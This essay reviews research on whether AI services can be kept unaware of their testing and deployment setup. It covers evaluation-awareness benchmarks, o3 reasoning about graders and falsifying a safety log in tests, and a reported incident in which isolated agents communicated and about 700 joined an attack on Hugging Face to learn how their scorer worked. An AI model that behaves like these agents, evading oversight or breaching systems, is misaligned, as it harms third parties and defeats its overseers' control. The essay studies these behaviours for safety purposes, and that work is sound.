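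Newer models do somewhat better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The human score of 0.92 comes from a different set of transcripts, so we can't tell from it whether people would still do better than the models.

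Some of this apparent awareness is probably a reaction to writing style. When six models judged one another's ordinary conversations, all six judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least like tests. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, although it should have made no difference.

The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked about the likely motive behind certain coding and office tasks, but more than 89% of the time when they asked about the origin of the same tasks. Both answers can be reasonable, because people build tests out of real work. The researchers treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that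 the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Another approach looks for the distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. For each layer, the researchers made a steering vector from the difference between the two kinds of prompt, then checked how well it separated new prompts. The vectors separated prompts better in larger models, a trend the paper describes as a power law. Forecasts based on that curve would be unreliable. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they didn't fit, and the largest Gemma model was an outlier. The quantity they plotted, the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, also can't exceed 0.5, so the curve must eventually flatten.

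Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such internal signals with what models write. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models, this direction separated real chats from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness. Prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about testing. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made such remarks more common in most of the models they tried this on.

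The distinction between tests and chats was already present in two Olmo models before any post-training, and supervised fine-tuning made it clearer. A service can therefore inherit it from pretraining. However, the direction that separates the two may partly track how formal the text is, and recognising a style common in tests is easier for a model than knowing that it is being tested.

Small models seem to rely mostly on style. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) had six models with up to about 14 billion weights classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than five billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting (such as multiple-choice options) or details that looked made up. In the larger models, that share was about 60%, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working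 out what someone might want to test.

Explanations don't always match the process that produced an answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each word contributed to the classification. The top 5% of words and word pieces accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and about 45% in the larger. Rewriting the prompts to remove telltale wording changed the classification in 48% of cases on average. The study didn't test much larger models. If the trend continues in them, a company could fool a small service by removing giveaways from the format of its tests, but would have to make the whole situation plausible to fool a large one.

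### What developers report

Developers publish their own findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described verbalised awareness of being tested rising from 20% to 80% during training. In the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models, and internal activations that largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had been modest so far. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words.

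OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. It also warns that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the trend continues, counts of written remarks about testing will therefore become less informative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

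These rates alone don't show that a model can tell tests from real use. A model that said "this is a test" every time would score perfectly on a set that contained only tests. To learn whether a service recognises tests, a developer also has to count how often it says the same thing to customers.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models think about grading even when nobody asks them to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, calls this metagaming. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a model, it means reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task as described. A coding agent that wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work is metagaming,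 whether or not such tests exist.

The study followed o3, an OpenAI model, through part of the reinforcement learning that built up its capabilities, before any safety training. The training tasks included no alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When researchers gave such tests to saved copies of the model, the share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't started calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

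Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a safety log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Training seems to have made o3 consider more often whether it was being tested, but o3 did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards. In terms of the scheduler example, its starting odds may have gone up without it learning anything new about the cues.

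Incentives also made a difference. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it, and several measures of awareness rose over training. The increase disappeared when Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, so it was apparently responding to the consequences of its score.

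Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of the capabilities training under study and the released model, metagaming in an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test with the deployment threshold, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. This last result may be a real improvement, or the model may have learned to leave such reasoning unwritten, and the researchers couldn't yet tell which.

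Metagaming was much rarer in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns from public traffic. The two rates can't be compared because they come from different models and count different things. The confirmed samples contained reasoning about grading or oversight but showed no awareness of the deployment environment, which fits a habit carried over from training better than an accurate reading of the situation. These counts would miss any reasoning that the models didn't write down.

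### How much the traces reveal

Models often guess wrong about who is grading them and how. A model may recognise that it is in an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction, when it actually rewards refusing. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5, the model sometimes inferred that it was being evaluated but thought Redwood Research was running the test. In the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, o3 used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose name for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

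o3's other vocabulary is just as hard to interpret. During training, it increasingly wrote about "watchers", a "scoreboard" and an "aggregator", usually meaning something that would monitor or grade it. It also used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably. When the researchers pushed its activations towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment", the results were inconsistent, and sometimes both changes removed the same misaligned action. They concluded that the contrast between testing and deployment was probably the wrong concept for this model. If so, the question of whether a service thinks it is being tested may have no definite answer.

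A critic of the published transcripts questioned the definition of metagaming. A model receives only text, and nothing in the text marks where the task ends and its grading begins. The person who set the task may want the model to consider how a reader will judge the result, or may object to this. To find out which, the model has to think about that person's intentions, and that could already count as metagaming.

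The critic's main example was a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset that asked o3 whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". o3 tried at length to recall which dataset the question came from and what its authors had meant. The critic considered this a sensible response to an ambiguous question, much like what a careful person would do. The study had itself presented the transcript as an example of reasoning that is hard to interpret, so the disagreement is mostly about whether "metagaming" is a useful label for it.

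That objection is a good reason not to treat every such trace as a sign of bad intent, but a much weaker reason to think that services are ignorant of their substrate. Even if o3's reasoning was entirely proper, the model used what it knew about datasets, developers and graders to decide how to answer.

### Logs, files and error messages

A service that can run programs can inspect its set-up directly instead of relying on hints in its instructions. A coding agent can look up which processor it is using, list the folders on the machine and read the logs of earlier runs. A single command can identify a chip that the model would be very unlikely to work out from its own rounding errors. Error messages can be just as revealing, because engineers write them to help people find faults. If an upload fails with a message that a policy server blocked it, the service can learn that the server exists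 and see one example of what it blocks.

Evidence of this kind can outweigh many weaker cues combined. Suppose a folder containing a grading program is 1,000 times as common in tests as in ordinary work. Finding one would raise the scheduler's odds of being in a test from 1:9 to about 111:1, much further than the five earlier cues did together. The ratio would be much lower at a company that writes grading software, where such folders are common in ordinary work. Testers can also plant misleading files or simulate the whole machine, so a command's output is reliable only if the system that returns it is.

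An agent can also look for evidence. As o3's training progressed, it wrote more about reward and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. An agent that suspects it is being tested can check by opening another file, and can keep checking for as long as its permissions and budget allow.

Anomalies often prompt agents to investigate their set-up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Unintended faults made some tasks impossible, and the agents that looked for a way around their task were usually those given an impossible one. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated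 with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents had correctly inferred a fact about their deployment that nobody had told them and that no training document could have contained. But they also concluded, from a published paper about the test, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The agents put a great deal of effort into evading it, and their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

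Hundreds of agents shared the mistaken belief, but their agreement was not independent evidence, because they were relying on the same paper and on one another's messages. Their error also shows that wrong beliefs about the substrate offer little protection, since plans based on a false picture of the scorer still led to a real break-in. The counts are approximate because METR's records were slightly incomplete and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

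The incident also weakens Drexler's proposal to start every task from the same saved state, because resetting a model does not erase what previous runs have left in shared storage. The agents started separately, but one that arrived about ten hours after the message board opened received a summary of what an earlier agent with the same task had found.

### A translator and a coding agent

A translation service that receives one passage, returns one translation and keeps no record sees only that passage and its instructions. If the passage contains one cue as strong as those in the scheduler example, the probability that the service is being tested rises from 10% to 25%. Two independent cues of that strength raise it to 50%. The service never learns whether the customer liked the translation or whether a filter changed it, and it can't ask for another passage to get more evidence.

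A coding agent that works for several hours may read hundreds of files and command outputs, each of which can be almost uninformative on its own. But if each cue is only 1.1 times as common in tests as in ordinary use, 58 independent cues are enough to raise the odds that the agent is being tested from 1:9 to about 28:1. Cues from the same machine will overlap, so the agent would need more than 58, but it has plenty. It also sees evidence of ordinary use, such as years of untidy changes to a program and complaints from users. Needham and colleagues found higher scores on agent transcripts than on chats, which is consistent with agents seeing more cues, though the transcripts also differ from chats in other ways.

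An AI service that sees few cues can still infer something about its set-up. A translation service might recognise a sentence from a well-known benchmark and conclude that it is being tested. It would still learn nothing about its chips, its server or last week's filter, all of which a coding agent might find in a log. If the company stores the service's earlier translations with customers' corrections and feeds them back in to keep the terminology consistent, the service also begins to see what happens to its answers after it has written them.

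## Keeping the knowledge out of the model

A coding agent can infer much more from the log line "upload blocked by policy server" if it has background knowledge of why companies run such servers. That knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so a developer might try to keep it out of the model. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before training. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Most tests of either method concern medicine or dangerous biology, and only a few experiments have removed text about AI itself.

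### Filtering before training and unlearning afterwards

Training data contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter must use little computing on each one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. A language model first extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training data for those terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks. A classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled examples, scored the rest, and the filter dropped those above a chosen threshold. The classifier lets the filter keep harmless documents that contain the terms, such as a school lesson that mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

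O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the term search had caught, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the unwanted biology when they rated each possible answer separately. The format matters because a model can score 46% on the original four-choice test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers found no overall loss on subjects other than biology.

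Unlearning has to work on a model that has already learned the material. Circuit breaking, one of the more durable methods, does this with adapters. Let *h*₀(*x*) be the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *h*(*x*) its activations with the adapters attached. Training tries to make

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖ small if *x* is harmless, and

cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)) close to 0 if *x* is about the unwanted subject.

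The first quantity is the distance between two lists of numbers. The second is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model should therefore process harmless text as before but lose its usual response to the unwanted subject. As with other adapters, though, the original knowledge may remain in the model underneath.

Before any retraining, the two methods worked about equally well. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens about the unwanted biology. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the unlearning methods did. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, from which the filtered models gained no knowledge of the biology.

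Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good text about dangerous biology than to get the computing power. Text about AI is free and plentiful, so ignorance of AI doesn't have this protection. A company could accidentally undo the filter by fine-tuning its service on old chatbot conversations.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given later. In another test, each of 1,000 biology questions was easy for a non-expert who had the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both included the abstract and retrained the model. Similarly, a filtered coding agent could look up what a policy server does, or read about it in a manual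 on the machine it is using.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models falsehoods, using a language model to rewrite the biology texts with errors. Adding these texts to the training data worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the unwanted biology. The researchers suspect that the false texts still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well. By the same logic, a service trained on texts about an invented monitoring system might be wrong about the details but more likely to consider that something was monitoring it.

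### Filtering word by word

Useful and unwanted text often appear in the same document. A news story about a parcel depot, for example, may include one sentence about the language model that answers its phones. To show how much a model can learn from such fragments, Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

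Token-level filtering targets the fragments and keeps the rest of the document. Training normally lowers a loss that adds up how improbable the model rated each token, and the filter gives each term a weight *m*ₜ:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. In the depot story, the model would not be trained to predict the words "language model". It would still read them before predicting the rest of the sentence, so it could learn something about them. Rathi and Radford therefore also tried replacing unwanted tokens with a placeholder, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text.

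The experiments used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring one to preserve, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or the other subjects to be preserved. They were also ten times more robust to retraining than models treated with a leading unlearning method.

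Rathi and Radford also express the effect as a slowdown. If a filtered model needs an amount of computing *C* to reach a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered one needs only *C*′, the slowdown is *C*/*C*′. For the largest models it was more than 7,000 with token filtering and around 30 with document filtering, and it grew with size. Suppose the loss is *a*/*C*ᵇ without filtering and *A*/*C*ᵈ with it, where *d* is smaller than *b*. Setting *A*/*C*ᵈ equal to *a*/*C*′ᵇ gives

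*C*/*C*′ = *kC*ʳ, with *r* = 1 − *d*/*b*,

where *k* does not depend on *C*. Since *r* is positive, the slowdown keeps growing as developers spend more. But the filtered model's own loss keeps falling too, as long as *d* is above zero. A very large filtered model could be far behind its unfiltered twin and still know more medicine than a small filtered model does, although part of the fall would come simply from better English. The largest model in this study is tiny by current standards, so it is hard to say how much a filtered leading model would still pick up.

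Filtering a whole web crawl also raises practical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the internet contains many languages and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if developers lower its threshold and spend enough on pretraining, though a lower threshold discards more harmless text.

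Developers could also change the order of the training data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on one task before another stored the two in separable circuits. Later refusal training could then be more targeted. This might make knowledge about the substrate easier to find and suppress, but the model would still have it.

### Removing text about AI

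In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered text about AI out of the training data. They were testing whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly when it plays the part of an AI system, rather than trying to keep the model ignorant of its substrate.

Their filter removed any document that contained certain terms, including "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" and "large language models". Other terms counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers adjusted the word list until it caught all 230 of their labelled examples of AI or similar beings in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the data. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed.

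A list this broad leads to filtering errors. "Transformers" was among the most common triggers, and the word can also refer to electrical equipment. One flagged document was mostly a podcast host advertising a free course on professional networking. A page mentioning that a depot uses robots to sort parcels would pass the filter if it contained nothing negative about them. Tice and colleagues describe the filtered data as free of most discussion of AI but still containing basic AI knowledge, so the resulting model should not be treated as ignorant of AI.

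They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different versions of the data. Some versions also included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. Each test question described such a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions with matching documents.

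| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about good behaviour | 9% | 13% |
| Filtered, with documents about good behaviour | 4% | 16% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 27% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Even on questions without matching documents, the model given good examples made misaligned choices only 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model and 22% for the filtered one. Once a model had the good examples, filtering made little difference after post-training. Adding bad examples made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training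 to target.

These results come from small models choosing between two options. The unfiltered model was also the most prone to favour an option because of its position. Since the researchers averaged over both orders, this bias pulls the result towards 50% and may account for a little of the gap between 45% and 31%. They could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 each.

The results in the table don't show whether filtering reduced self-location. The questions the models were asked before post-training even began by telling them that they were an AI. A set of personality questions with the same kind of opening provides slightly more relevant evidence. The filtered model's answers were nearer to chance than the unfiltered model's, and Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. The filter may therefore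 have removed some of the material that a model uses to fill in what "I" means once it accepts that it is an AI.

Post-training then erased most of the differences in personality. All the models were trained on the same 2.15 million conversations, about 300,000 of them from a collection of ChatGPT logs. If the filter had delayed self-location, the filtered model probably acquired it at this stage. Tice and colleagues have published their models, so it would be fairly easy to test the filtered and unfiltered ones on a task like identity leverage, where a model has to follow the instruction meant for AI systems. However, models this small might fail with or without the filter.

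### Models whose data end before computers

A filter that looks for words about AI will miss some documents. Vintage models offer a stricter test, because their developers use only text written before modern computers existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. That text should contain nothing about graphics chips or AI companies. It does contain some related ideas, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in 1920.

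Some later facts got in anyway. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The larger one can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date in the catalogue. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to catch anachronisms, but it missed some. Digitising the pages can add more, because the AI systems that read old print most accurately sometimes insert modern facts.

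To measure how much the old data hurt performance, they trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computing. The two did similarly well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie was worse on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad transcription probably explains part of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The gap therefore overstates how much ignorance itself hurts performance. A developer who wanted to withhold facts about AI would also have no reason to discard everything else written since 1930.

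Even a vintage model can learn a little about computers from its prompt. Given examples of Python programs, talkie sometimes wrote correct new ones, though all were single lines or small changes to an example. It once turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. A more capable vintage model could presumably learn much more from a technical manual.

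Talkie's knowledge of itself is very limited. Landymore reports in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that Duvenaud said the models are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cutoff date by introspection. That date is a fact about the training process, and the model's behaviour contains evidence of it. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable talkie rated descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and the ratings rose for events after 1930. An outsider can use this to estimate the date, but the model apparently can't. Duvenaud's "yet" suggests that its ignorance may be due as much to weakness as to missing data, in which case a stronger model trained on the same text could work out the date.

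In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked the chat version of talkie "Who are you?" without telling it anything about itself. It normally answers as a historical person or a member of a profession, and changing a single neuron can make it answer as a water-hen or an Egyptian sin-cleanser. Modern chatbots usually answer that they are AI models. We would expect this difference if models fill in "I" from their training text. Breen relied mainly on one question and used a compressed copy of the model, so we don't know what talkie might conclude if given more clues.

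Modern AI systems also helped to train talkie. Its post-training began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its replies, and talkie learned from conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Such a judge could also reward replies that sound like a modern assistant's, even if no training text mentioned AI.

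*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a greater effort to keep modern influence out. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In post-training, each answer could use only words from a particular old passage and a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models still had a part in this, because Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions and a language model judged the quality of the examples.

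To look for leaks, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 onwards. If a correct year wasn't required, one version of TypewriterLM knew about 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and talkie knew about 0.9%. But the models were also poor at recalling events from before their cutoffs, managing 20.3% and 53.3%. If they recall leaked events as readily as earlier ones, we can divide the first pair of figures by the second:

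0.6/20.3 ≈ 3% and 0.9/53.3 ≈ 2%.

These are rough estimates of the share of later events that got into the training data. They are based on fewer than ten answers per model, too few to tell which model is cleaner. The true shares may well be higher, because a model is less likely to recall an event mentioned in a stray footnote than one discussed in hundreds of books.

The researchers traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue can list every volume under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s may appear to predate 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also mention another group's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". The texts were old enough, but scanning them had added information about how the training data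 was made.

Larger vintage models would make a better test. On a common-sense benchmark, talkie does only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, and thought they could eventually collect enough old text to match the original ChatGPT. They do not seem to have released the GPT-3-level model by early December.

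### Whether to withhold AI research

A developer could instead leave out only research on how people train, test and monitor AI systems. Tice and colleagues mention chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Detailed accounts of the method could help a model infer when its reasoning is being monitored. Published research can influence what agents do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, based their idea of the scorer on a paper about the test. But if they could look the paper up while they worked, leaving it out of the training data would not have helped.

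Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models describe themselves mainly from what they have read about AI assistants. If so, a model trained without that text would have much less information to describe itself with, and it might also have less reason to expect tests and graders. This is another argument for removing the text, though Blandfort and Pawar don't propose doing so.

Withholding the research could be useful even if the model learns it later. A model that hasn't read about training while its goals are forming may be less able to fake good behaviour to keep those goals, the kind of scheming Carlsmith examined. Tice and colleagues hope their documents about good behaviour might help at the same stage by giving a model better tendencies before post-training begins. There is no evidence yet for either idea.

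The main objection is that a model may need to know about bad behaviour to avoid it. Many of the documents that worked so well for Tice and colleagues describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A filtered model is trained on almost no such documents. The objection also has support from studies of offensive language, in which models pretrained on less of it were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it after safety training.

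Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where their filtered models learned to refuse questions better than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation that may reconcile these results. Filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as a laboratory technique, but not on general tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as rudeness. By that account, developers could probably keep a model from knowing how a particular monitoring tool works. They would have much more trouble keeping it from learning that somebody may check its answers, because people check one another's work in text of every kind and period. A capable model may also infer some of the missing details from the remaining text.

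A coding service that helps engineers build AI systems needs to know how such systems work, as does a service that tests other models for safety problems. For these services, a filter would remove knowledge they need along with the risk. A translation service would lose less, although it would make more mistakes in articles about AI. It is unclear whether a company would pay for a separate model to keep its translator ignorant.

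O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the sensitive material and keeping that material in a separate database, which the model can consult only when it is working for trusted users. This could avoid some of this conflict, at least for companies that keep their weights private. A database of knowledge about the substrate could be open only to certain services, so that one scheduling repairs in a data centre would get the hardware manuals while a translator would get nothing. This is close to Drexler's idea of giving each service the information its task requires, but it wouldn't work for an agent with open access to the web, which could find much of the same material there.

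## Whether competition leaves room for narrow services

A company is unlikely to run a service that is ignorant of its substrate unless doing so saves money or attracts customers. In 2019 Drexler described specialised systems supplying specialised services, and he saw no compelling reason to prefer a single general agent. By 2023 one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single broad system would be too complex. He also thought generality made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt a general model to a task and get better results, lower costs and more reliable behaviour.

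That keeps the services model alive, but a narrow task doesn't make the model behind it ignorant.

### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised the problem at the start, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler. He broadly accepted that AI services would replace people at most difficult mental work well before any single system could do nearly all of it, but he doubted that collections of services would stay competitive. He thought a powerful service would be hard to make safe by itself, and weak services would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

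Ngo argued that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. He didn't object to systems with parts, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify, or even understand, what each part does, since training a whole system at once was already beating hand-designed pieces.

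He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to put them in one system, especially one that can learn new tasks without retraining. This objection has held up best, because it comes close to describing a foundation model. It is also the most damaging to the idea that services can stay ignorant, since every service built on a model can draw on the information it contains.

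Even if bounded services did all the work, an overseer would have to combine them for new tasks. Ngo expected it to need a broad understanding of the world and long periods to carry out and monitor its plans. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about how well an overseer divided this way would compete. He also expected companies to remove people from the process for efficiency, and perhaps to end up with one system told to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

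In 2023 Drexler replied, in effect, that practical applications were still becoming collections of different models and tools. He granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. Both men's views find some support in a modern coding agent that calls a search tool, a calculator and several copies of one model with different prompts. The agent divides roles much as Drexler expected, but most of its parts have the same knowledge.

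### The condition for survival

An ignorant service can persist in a market if

*S* + *V* > *L*.

*S* is the money it saves per task compared with a general model. *V* is the value that buyers or regulators put on its ignorance, such as a higher price or a lower insurance premium. *L* is the value of the performance it gives up. The savings have to cover the cost of building a separate service, so

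*S* = *g* − *n* − *F*/*N*,

where *g* and *n* are the running costs per task of the general and the ignorant service, *F* is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the ignorant one, and *N* is the number of tasks in a year.

Suppose a parcel company translates 10 million delivery notes a year (the figures in this example are invented). A general model costs 0.5 cents per note. An ignorant translator costs 0.1 cents per note to run, plus $30,000 a year to build and maintain, for a total of 0.4 cents per note. But it makes two extra serious errors in every 10,000 notes, and each costs the company $10, which adds 0.2 cents per note. The company will therefore choose the general model unless it values the translator's ignorance at more than 0.1 cents per note, or $10,000 a year.

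With 30 million notes, the fixed cost falls to 0.1 cents per note and the saving rises to 0.3 cents. The ignorant translator then wins even if no customer values its ignorance. If the price of the general model later halves, the saving drops to 0.05 cents and the translator loses again, so a narrow service can lose its market even if it works as well as before.

*V* is the hardest term to estimate. Buyers can't easily confirm that a service is ignorant of its substrate, and few will pay extra for something they can't check. A regulator or insurer could instead ask for records of the training data.

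Published comparisons of specialist and general models help to estimate *S* and *L*, but they don't test ignorant services against knowledgeable ones. Most of the specialists are general models with extra training, and they probably retain much of their knowledge of computing.

### Medicine

The two most prominent comparisons in medicine reached opposite results. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on 500 items from HealthBench, which tests agreement with expert clinicians. The general models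 scored between 77 and 88 out of 100, compared with 62.6 and 61.3 for the clinical tools.

Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the answers. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers then added 100 questions based on real physician queries. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again scored higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their relevant interests.

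*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred the specialist service, OpenEvidence. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions without knowing the source. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

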